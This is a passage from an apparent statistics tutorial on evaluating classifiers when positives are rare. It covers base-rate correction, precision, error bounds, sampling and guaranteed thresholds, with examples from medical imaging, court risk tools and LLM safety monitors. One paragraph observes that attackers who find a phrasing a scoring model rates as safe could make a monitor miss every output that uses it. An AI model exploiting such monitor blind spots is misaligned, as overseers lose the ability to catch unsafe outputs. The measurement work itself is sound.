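| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

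Both methods pulled the estimate towards 50%, the second more strongly. The likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its training cases, where it made fewer mistakes than on new ones. A network that is right about 90% of the time in each class flags 18% of cases when 10% are positive, so the correction seems to have removed almost none of the false alarms. Error rates used for this correction should come from cases the classifier has not seen.

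Even the biased estimates improved accuracy. At a true base rate of 10%, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly before adjustment, 93.6% after adjustment with the estimated base rate, and 94.0% after adjustment with the true one.

Neither method is reliable when positives are rare. As the section on reference labels showed, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed specificity can double the estimated rate. The repeated correction also converges slowly. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in this experiment. But for the invented classifier with only two possible scores, used at a true base rate of 0.5%, the estimate goes from 50% to 14%, 5.7%, 3.4%, 2.5% and 1.9%, so after five rounds it is still almost four times the true rate.

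*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal version of Godau and colleagues' work, concludes from 30 imaging tasks that evaluators can estimate base rates accurately and reliably from the data. That is encouraging for moderate imbalance, but the lowest base rate in the 2023 experiments was about 9%, where the invented classifier's true flags would outnumber its false alarms by almost two to one. At 0.5%, there are 11 false alarms for each true flag, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects the estimate far more. For rare positives, a labelled random sample is safer, and the unlabelled methods are more useful for noticing a change. Lipton and colleagues prove that when only the base rate can shift, the distribution of the classifier's outputs changes if and only if the base rate does. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to label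 more cases, though a new kind of negative could also cause it.

### Correcting the probabilities

The odds form of Bayes' theorem from the first section works for a single score as well as for a flag. The likelihood ratio is then how much more often positives look like this case than negatives do, and it stays the same under base-rate shift. To convert a probability, one therefore divides out the old base-rate odds and multiplies by the new ones. With π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one,

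new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 on a balanced test set and 1 to 199 at a base rate of 0.5%. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 199, which is a probability of 9/208, or about 0.043. The same case gets a lower probability because, at the lower base rate, positives that look like it are much rarer than negatives that do.

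The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated, and when the base rate is low it magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 on a balanced test set become 0.33 and 0.83 at a base rate of 0.5%. Overconfident models, such as the reasoning monitors in the previous section, will remain overconfident after the correction.

The cost-based threshold applies to the corrected probabilities, so someone who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should flag every case above 1/101. Users who can't change the scores can move the threshold instead, which flags the same cases. A corrected probability of 1/101 corresponds to an original score of 0.67 at a base rate of 0.5%, and 0.95 at 0.05%.

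Correcting the probabilities but keeping the default 50% threshold can do harm. At a base rate of 0.5%, the invented classifier would then flag only cases with original scores above 0.995. It would find 182 of the 500 positives with about 53 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 77%. But the extra misses would more than triple its cost, from 9,975 to about 31,800.

### What happened on 30 imaging tasks

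Godau and colleagues measured what goes wrong when developers skip these steps. They examined thresholds and metrics as well as the growing calibration error reported in the first section.

Correcting the scores with the deployment frequencies largely kept calibration error from growing. Thresholds chosen on the balanced test data were further from the best available threshold when the deployment sets were more imbalanced. Common metrics that depend on the base rate, such as accuracy and F1, became worse guides to performance on the deployment sets. Expected cost remained a good guide when the researchers calculated it with the deployment frequencies.

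In the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration reduced expected cost by about 25%. It required only the new class frequencies, with no retraining or labelled images from the deployment setting. Yet only one of the 53 publications the researchers checked mentioned recalibration.

The 25% saving is an average for particular costs and ratios, so it doesn't predict the saving for another classifier. The experiment also didn't test very rare positives. Its largest imbalance, 10 to 1, is a base rate of about 9%, where the correction divides the odds by 10. At a base rate of 0.5%, it divides them by 199, so an uncorrected score is wrong by a much larger factor. The results also show the correction's value only when its main assumption is true, because the researchers created the imbalance by resampling the same image collections. This ensured that positives looked the same in both sets, as did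 negatives.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models of antibiotic resistance at three of their four medical centres, applied them to the fourth, and used the same odds formula to correct the predictions to the fourth centre's resistance rate. Across 20 combinations of model and hospital, the correction reduced average calibration error from 0.044 to 0.033, with improvement in 15 of them. In five combinations, the hospital's rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The error fell in four of these, and their average fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

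They also resampled their data to imitate a hospital with a 40% resistance rate. In that test the correction reduced the median error by 70% (from 0.20 to 0.06), compared with 25% between real hospitals. The shift in the resampled data was larger, so there was more error to remove. It also changed only the base rate, while real hospitals differ in other ways that a single change in the odds can't correct. Even the 25% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used each held-out hospital's true resistance rate, which a real user would have to estimate.

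Few developers have adopted the workflow so far. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, in which only two of 11 teams explicitly recalibrated their scores. One of the two won, using Godau and colleagues' method to recalibrate for 100 negatives per positive. Recalibration can't explain the win, because it keeps the cases in the same order and all three of the competition's metrics depend only on that order. Organisers who want teams to produce usable probabilities have to score those probabilities directly.

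### Precision at a stated base rate

Evaluators with an enriched test set should report precision at a base rate they name. They can use the formula from the first section, or give each false alarm in their counts a weight:

precision at π′ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = (positives / negatives in the test set) × (1 − π′) / π′.

The invented classifier's test set had 500 cases of each class. At a base rate of 0.5%, negatives outnumber positives 199 to 1, so each false alarm in the test counts 199 times. The 25 false alarms become 4,975, and precision is 450/5,425, or 8.3%. This weighting also magnifies the effect of chance variation in the number of false alarms. With 20 false alarms in the test instead of 25, precision would be 10.2%, and with 30 it would be 7.0%.

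The oesophagus competition shows how much precision can fall on real images when positives become rarer. Its test set had 3,232 images with early cancer and 23,176 without, so about 12% were positive. On this full set, the best system had an AUROC of 0.92, and its precision was 32.0% at the threshold that found 90% of cancers. The organisers then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the positives to reach 100 negatives per positive, a ratio they considered realistic for routine surveillance. Median precision fell to 3.5%. Applying the formula to the original 32.0% gives 3.3%.

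When a paper states its base rate, readers can also convert its results to their own base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, one of the language models it tested as a monitor, has a precision of 89% at a base rate of 8%. Dividing the odds after a flag by the odds before it gives a likelihood ratio of about 95. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same ratio gives a precision of 32%. Without the original base rate, readers could infer almost nothing from the 89% about the precision at their own.

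The conversion can't correct a false-positive rate that the benchmark underestimated. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the benchmark's harmless examples, so its calculated precision is 100% at every base rate. If its true false-positive rate were one in 1,000, and it missed 31% of harmful examples as it did on the benchmark, its precision would be about 98% at a base rate of 8% and about 78% at 0.5%.

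Average precision can be converted in the same way. Siblini and colleagues proposed calculating the weighted precision at the score of each positive and then averaging, with the same reference base rate for every dataset. This removes the effect of one dataset containing a larger share of positives than another. The choice of reference rate can still change which classifier ranks first. In the oesophagus competition, the best AUPRC on the full test set was 0.822, but at 100 to 1 a different team had the best result, 0.532. For a deployment decision, the reference should be the base rate in use. If that rate is uncertain, evaluators can report the result at both ends of the plausible range.

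### How strong a flag has to be

The same arithmetic works backwards, from a target precision to the classifier that would reach it. A precision of 50% means that the odds after a flag are 1, so the flag's likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), has to be at least

(1 − π) / π.

For another target precision α, this is multiplied by α / (1 − α).

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision | Highest false-positive rate at 90% sensitivity |
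|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 3% | 32 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.91% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.45% |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 0.045% |

At a base rate of 0.5%, the hypothetical classifier's likelihood ratio of 18 is too low by a factor of 11, and even perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 20.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this requirement to the tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. These tools assess more than a million defendants a year. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested again for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6.

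The most detailed evidence comes from 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, whom a tool called COMPAS had scored. Its high-risk label for violence had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In this dataset, where 17.3% of people were counted as violent reoffenders, the label's precision was 47%. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio gives a precision of 12%.

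Recalibrating the scores makes the low probabilities accurate, but it doesn't separate dangerous defendants from others any better. Pollanen proves that any change to the scores that keeps people in the same order leaves every available likelihood ratio unchanged.

Raising the threshold changes the likelihood ratio but also causes more misses. With normally distributed scores, the invented classifier reaches the required 199 at a false-positive rate of about 0.28%, where it finds 56% of positives. A weak classifier can't reach a high ratio without missing nearly all positives. One of the most widely used court tools has an AUROC of about 0.65 for violence. If its scores were normally distributed, a threshold high enough for a ratio of 32 would find fewer than one in a million of the people who go on to offend. Real scores aren't normal, but Pollanen also expects that a threshold this strict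 would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

One objection is that courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release. If judges detain the most dangerous, the base rate among all defendants is higher than 3%. Pollanen replies that even a 6% base rate would require a ratio of about 16. That answers the objection unless judges are very good at identifying dangerous defendants.

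The ratio of 4.3 may also not carry over from Florida. The label in the Broward data covers more than violent felonies committed before trial, so moving from 17.3% to 3% changes what the label means as well as the base rate. But the validation studies of other tools suggest similarly low ratios, and the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if 4.3 were wrong by a factor of five.

The right precision target depends on what follows a flag. Pollanen chose 50% by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not". If a flag leads to someone reading a conversation for two minutes, a precision of 1% can be acceptable if misses are bad enough. Locking up eight people to prevent one offence needs a much stronger justification.

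### Whether sensitivity and specificity carry over

Every conversion so far assumes that the classifier catches the same share of positives and flags the same share of negatives in the new setting. This is reasonable when evaluators sample at random within each class, or when a disease simply becomes more common (see the first section).

The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same is less plausible when the base rate differs because the population does. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which covered 416 studies of medical tests. Within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence. In all eight meta-analyses with a statistically significant link to prevalence, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%,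 the estimated specificity of CT scans for blood clots in the lung fell from 97% to 58%, while estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%.

A later analysis of 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews found the same pattern for specificity, while sensitivity tended to be higher where prevalence was higher. Prevalence doesn't cause these differences directly, so some other factor must change both the prevalence and the cases.

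Differences in severity can change a test's error rates along with the base rate. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar in diabetes. In a high-risk population, more of the healthy people are just below the cut-off and more of the ill people are far above it. The test then raises more false alarms and misses fewer cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by moving the population's average while keeping the cut-off fixed. Sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%, and likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Chatbot misuse also varies in severity, so the same effect may occur in a service with many borderline users.

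The Cochrane analysis gives a rough idea of how large these changes typically are. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had about half the odds of correctly clearing a negative and about one and a half times the odds of catching a positive. Suppose the invented classifier's results came from a high-prevalence clinic and changed by these amounts in a low-prevalence one. Its specificity would rise from 95% to about 97.6%, and its sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 86%. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision would be about 15% instead of the predicted 8%, but the classifier would miss 70 positives per 100,000 cases instead of 50. The prediction error matters, but it is small compared with the drop in precision from 94.7% on the balanced test set.

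Both analyses left out studies that recruited ill and healthy people separately, because such studies have no natural prevalence. Artificially enriched test sets like these can lead to the opposite error. When evaluators pair obvious positives with easy negatives, the predicted precision is too high, as in the first section's infection test. So how evaluators gathered the cases indicates which way the conversion is likely to be wrong.

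Sometimes the odds correction should not be applied at all. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are older people with a 10% risk of a disease and half are younger people with a 1% risk, so the base rate is 5.5%. At a second clinic, 90% of patients are older, so the base rate is 9.1%, but each group's risk is the same. A model that predicts 10% for older patients and 1% for younger ones is already right in both clinics. The correction would raise its predictions at the second clinic to 16% and 1.7%, because it counts the patients' ages twice.

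In what statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the probability of the outcome for any given case doesn't. Lipton and colleagues connect it with predicting an effect from its causes, the reverse of recognising a disease from its symptoms. Court tools predict future behaviour from a person's history, and the antibiotic models rely partly on earlier infections and treatments, so neither is a clear case of base-rate shift. This may partly explain why the correction worked less well between hospitals than on resampled data.

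A labelled sample from the new setting can show which assumption is closer to the truth. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating how common something is from a classifier's output, suggests comparing this sample with the original one to see which properties stayed the same. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the odds correction is appropriate. If the share of positives at each score stayed the same, the scores need no correction. If neither stayed the same, the classifier needs a new evaluation, because the cases look different or the labels have changed meaning.

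The easiest local check is to compare predicted and observed precision, since someone usually reviews the flagged cases anyway. Of 400 flags from the invented classifier at a base rate of 0.5%, about 33 should be correct. A result of 10 or 80 would mean that the assumed base rate, the error rates or both were wrong. A result near 33 is only limited evidence that both are right, because errors in them can cancel out. For example, a likelihood ratio of 9 at a base rate of 1% gives about the same precision as a ratio of 18 at 0.5%.

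Local labels can also improve the correction itself. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shifts the log-odds of every score by one constant, chosen so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in a labelled pilot sample. Unlike the formula with two known base rates, this also corrects for scores that are generally too high or too low. The audit then sets its thresholds on a second group of labelled cases and measures performance on a third, so that no case is used both to choose a setting and to evaluate it. When positives are rare, all three groups have to be large. A pilot sample of 1,000 cases at a base rate of 0.5% contains about five positives, and one more or one fewer would change the corrected odds by about a fifth.

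## Having enough cases to bound a rare error

Suppose a classifier catches all 100 positives in its test set. Its measured miss rate is 0%, but a classifier that misses 2% of positives would also catch all 100 about 13% of the time. A test with no misses rules out only high miss rates, and ruling out lower ones takes more positives.

### What zero errors prove

Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of positives, and assume that each miss is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no misses is then (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the usual limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

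(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 positives, where the rule gives 10%, and 26% for ten positives, where the rule gives 30%.

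The table shows how many positives a test needs if the classifier misses none of them, and how many random cases evaluators must label to find that many.

| Miss rate to rule out | Positives needed | Random cases at 0.5% | Random cases at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 600,000 | 6,000,000 |

An enriched test set avoids most of this labelling.

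When positives are rare, measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels than measuring sensitivity. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) compare the variance of the two estimates from N random cases. The variance is A(1 − A)/N for accuracy A and Se(1 − Se)/(Nπ) for sensitivity Se, where π is the base rate, because only the positives provide information about sensitivity. About 200 random cases are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within three percentage points. At a base rate of 0.5%, measuring a sensitivity of 90% to the same precision takes about 77,000 cases.

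The upper limit on a classifier's miss rate is easy to misread as an estimate of that rate. If one classifier catches all 100 positives in its test set and another catches all 1,000 in its own, their limits are 3% and 0.3%, but the first may be just as good. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use the rule of three for side effects that didn't appear in trials, which can similarly make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

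The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a test would find no errors at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula. In the approximation above, the 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%.

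Evaluators who check many dangerous subtypes need this extra confidence. If a classifier misses 1% of the positives in each of 20 subtypes, and evaluators test 299 positives of each, there is a 64% chance that at least one subtype will show no misses. To keep that chance below 5%, they need about 600 positives of each subtype.

Language model developers often report failure rates of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which a model never misgraded its work in 2,800 runs, and a 0.0% result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. If the 2,800 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.11%, or around 1,070 failures in a million runs. A reader can't calculate a limit for the 0.0% result without knowing the number of runs.

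When two models both make no errors in a test, the test also can't show which one is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the trained model typically produced no insecure answers. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the training had made insecure answers rarer.

### When the test finds some errors

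The same reasoning works when the classifier misses x of n positives. The upper limit is the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. With x = 0, this is the equation for the rule of three. For a two-sided 95% interval, evaluators put 2.5% at each end, and find the lower limit from the chance of x or more misses. This is the exact binomial interval, also named after Clopper and Pearson. The MagicSchool judge that caught all 12 of its test failures had a lower bound on sensitivity of 73.5% because the researchers used the two-sided version. The one-sided bound is 77.9%.

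The invented classifier missed 50 of 500 positives, so the two-sided interval for its miss rate runs from about 7.5% to 13%. It raised 25 false alarms among 500 negatives, so the interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 3.3% to 7.3%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone means precision could be anywhere from 6% to 12%.

A common shortcut for a 95% interval is the observed miss rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of cases. When there are no misses, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the classifier never errs. The exact interval's upper limit stays above zero even then. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact interval's lower limit is often zero for a rare failure, so it may not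 show that the failure can happen at all.

A test that allows no misses will reject many good classifiers. The table gives the number of positives needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a classifier passes if its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit.

| Misses allowed | Positives needed | Chance that a good classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
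| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

Evaluators have to choose a row before they start testing. If they test 299 positives, see one miss and add cases until they reach the next row, a classifier with a 1% miss rate gets several chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing exceeds 5%.

### Repeated patients and repeated prompts

All these limits assume independent cases. Ten X-rays of one patient aren't independent, because a tumour that is hard to see in one is probably hard to see in the others. Suppose a classifier catches all 300 positive images in a test, but the images come from 30 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1% if the images are independent. If each patient's images are either all caught or all missed, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%. Evaluators who don't know how similar the images are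 should use the 9.5% limit.

When a test finds enough errors to measure the similarity, they can do better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With s_i as the score on question i, s̄ as the average score and n as the number of questions,

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

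where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, these products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to the results of Anthropic's models on three public tests. Two of the tests have several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, includes each maths problem in several languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

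| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The loss varies from test to test, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the calculation, but according to its documentation, most evaluations of language models still report no error bars.

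Running the same prompt many times has a similar limit. Miller splits the variance of a test score into the part from the choice of questions and the part from randomness in the model's answers. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

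Variants of one prompt often succeed or fail together, even though they may look like new cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test of thousands of versions that never used 2/7 would have missed most of the failures. A random sample of the versions gives a fair estimate of the failure rate on that problem, but little information about other problems. If the invented classifier's test set contains 300 rewordings of ten attacks, it is cautious to count them as ten cases when estimating the error rate on other attacks.

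### Sampling where positives are likely

Labelling random cases wastes effort, because nearly all of them are obvious negatives. In stratified sampling, evaluators sort the cases into groups, or strata, usually by a classifier's score. They label a random sample from each group and weight the results by the size of the group. If N_h of the N cases are in group h, and a share p_h of its sample is positive, then

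estimated base rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h.

The same weighting corrects for verification bias. Poor scores don't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and the scores only affect which cases they review.

EU law requires social media companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. To measure sensitivity, a company has to estimate how many rule-breaking posts it left up. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value requires labeling about 95,900 randomly chosen posts. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) proposed stratified sampling for this task in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. In six Reddit communities, where between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

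The Reserve Bank of Australia tested a similar design for a tool that searches its notes of conversations with businesses. In a simulation described in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 cases from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

These savings can disappear when positives are very rare. Suppose a classifier flags the 10,000 highest-scoring cases out of 1,000,000. It flags 400 of the 500 positives and misses the other 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Evaluators label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged cases.

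In the flagged group they find about 40 positives and correctly estimate a total of about 400. In the other group they have a 90% chance of finding none. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 990,000 cases could be positive. That is about 2,970 possible misses, so the evaluators can conclude only that sensitivity is above 400/3,370, or about 12%. If they find one positive, it represents 990 in the whole group and the estimate falls to 29%, so no result in this group gives an estimate near 80%.

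A useful limit requires many more labels in the unflagged group. If evaluators label about 99,000 of these cases, they should find around ten positives, and the lower limit on sensitivity rises to about 70%. A simple random sample would need roughly 120,000 labels for a similar limit, so stratifying saves little. The difficulty is finding the positives that the classifier scored low, and its score doesn't help much with that.

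Corrections for verification bias are unstable for the same reason. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* discusses a test for cervical disease for which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. None of the examined women who tested negative had the disease, so the weighted estimate of sensitivity was 100%. If one of them had had the disease, the estimate would have been 70%.

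Sorting the unflagged cases with a different model can help if that model gives high scores to some of the positives that the first one missed. Wei and colleagues did this in their main simulation, where a language model sorted the comments that a simple keyword filter had left up. They also recommend labeling a small pilot sample from each group to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)). In the example above, about five sixths of the labels would go to the unflagged group because it is so large. If a group's pilot sample contained no positives, this formula would give the group no further labels, so Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group's pilot results.

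Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single cases. If evaluators make a case ten times as likely to enter the sample, they count it as a tenth of a case. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, and it matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven comparisons. Kim and colleagues used a similar method to find the number combinations that caused failures in their maths problems. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs. Their method also distinguished two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same problem.

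Those savings depend on failures clustering around inputs that the method can find. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem that are hardest to measure, those with too few failures to estimate a failure rate. They could also check every answer automatically, whereas a person may have to label each chatbot conversation.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of failures that safety training has made rare. They shift the trained model's word probabilities towards those of the original model, and then past them, until failures are common enough to count. They then extrapolate to the trained model's own failure rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from much larger direct tests. But the method requires access to both models' probabilities, and it assumes that the trend continues into the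 range where nobody has observed a failure. The rule of three doesn't need that assumption, though it gives a limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate.

### Showing that one classifier is better than another

Developers often want to show a small improvement, which can take more cases than bounding an error rate. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones. Of these papers, 126 were about classification, and only 13% of those tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Their median test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy over the next-best method was 0.01, or five images out of 500.

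Whether five images mean anything depends on how often the two models disagree. If both are right or both are wrong on an image, it can't show which is better. So Christodoulou and colleagues count the images that only model A gets right and those that only model B gets right. Before seeing any results, they treat every combination of the underlying probabilities as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution for p₁, the probability that only A is right, and p₂, the probability that only B is right. With x₁ and x₂ as the two counts, this is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for a set of shares that add up to one:

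Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2).

They draw many pairs of values from it. The share of pairs in which p₁ is no larger than p₂ is the probability that A isn't really better, which they call the probability of a false claim. If the two models had tied, this probability would be 50%.

Papers rarely report x₁ and x₂. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated them from the two accuracies and an assumed share of images that both models get right. They measured this share for five networks on 12 other imaging tasks and found a median of 67%, with quartiles of 47% and 83%. When a value was impossible for a paper, they used the nearest possible one. The table shows their method applied to models with accuracies of 75% and 74% on 500 images.

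| Assumed share that both get right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (lowest possible) | 130 | 125 | 38% |
| 67% | 40 | 35 | 28% |
| 74% (highest possible) | 5 | 0 | 2% |

Under the median assumption, the probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 30% in 58% of them. A test set would need to be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01. In the example above, 4,000 images with an overlap of 67% would reduce the probability of a false claim to about 5%.

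The 86% comes from only 43 of the 126 classification papers, because the others didn't report what the calculation needs. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the calculation with the two quartiles and reached the same overall conclusion. But their rule for impossible values tends to overstate the probability of a false claim when models are accurate. If two models are 95% and 94% accurate, they must both be right on at least 89% of images, so 67% and 83% are both impossible and the method uses 89%. This assumes the two models never fail on the same image, which is unlikely when some images are hard for any model to classify. With 500 images, using 89% gives a probability of a false claim of about 25%, while using 93% would give about 11%.

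Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The calculation treats images as independent, even if several come from one patient, and doesn't account for developers who try many versions on the test set and report the best. The 86% figure is therefore uncertain, but a difference of five images in 500 is weak evidence under most plausible assumptions.

Developers who have both models' results don't need to assume an overlap. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of these differences. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, because models tend to score poorly on the same questions.

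For rare positives, the relevant sample size is again the number of positives. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of positives, as in the middle row of the table, showing a one-point gain in sensitivity takes about 4,000 positives. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample would need about 800,000 cases to include that many.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An organisation that has set a maximum miss rate can use the same limits to choose its threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied monitors that check a language model's output while the model writes it. A second model scores the output's safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold using a set of held-out labelled outputs, called calibration data.

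They compare two kinds of guarantee. The first holds on average over all the calibration sets that evaluators might have drawn. To keep the miss rate below ε, evaluators choose the least sensitive threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of unsafe outputs in the calibration data. For a limit of 1%, 99 unsafe outputs with no misses are enough. But this is only an average. If evaluators set the threshold to just catch all 99, the true miss rate will still exceed 1% in about 37% of calibration sets.

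The second guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Evaluators calculate an upper limit on the miss rate at each threshold and choose the least sensitive threshold whose limit is below ε. For a maximum miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the exact binomial limit requires at least 299 unsafe outputs with no misses, as in the table of allowed misses above. With 500 unsafe outputs and a maximum miss rate of 10%, the first method allows 49 misses and the second allows 38. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the second method when a single failure is costly and there is enough calibration data.

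A guarantee on one kind of error doesn't limit the other, since a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses anything. In most of their experiments, Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms, and the two threshold methods stayed within the limit. The share of unsafe outputs the monitor caught depended on the scores. It caught nearly all of them on a dataset its scoring model had been trained for, but fewer than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers and a general safety classifier supplied the scores. When they limited misses on maths problems instead, strict limits led to many false alarms.

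Both guarantees require the calibration data to be exchangeable with the data in use, which means that shuffling the two together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. The calculation treats the next unsafe output as one more draw from the same pool, so the output's chance of scoring on the wrong side of the threshold follows from the outputs already seen. Base-rate shift leaves both error rates unchanged, so it doesn't break either guarantee, but appearance shift can. If attackers find a phrasing that the scoring model rates as safe, the monitor could miss every output that uses it, even if the calibration data supported a 1% limit on the miss rate. More calibration data from old attacks would tighten the limit for those attacks, but it wouldn't provide a limit for the new one.

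## Testing under changes other than the base rate

The precision formula, the odds correction and the statistical guarantees all depend on positives and negatives looking the same in use as in the test. To measure how well a classifier works under appearance shift, evaluators have to test it on cases that differ from its training data in ways that future cases might, such as scans from another hospital or attacks on unfamiliar software. They should freeze the threshold first, because users have to set one before they know which of the new cases are positive.

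### How a threshold fails while AUROC holds

Suppose a new scanner raises all of the invented classifier's scores by half a standard deviation. Each positive still outranks the same negatives, so AUROC stays at 0.98, but more cases of both kinds now score above the old threshold. The table gives the results at a base rate of 0.5%, with normally distributed scores as before.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 |
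|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as tested | 0.98 | 90% | 95% | 50 | 4,975 |
| Every score higher | 0.98 | 96% | 87% | 19 | about 12,500 |
| Every score lower | 0.98 | 78% | 98% | 109 | about 1,600 |

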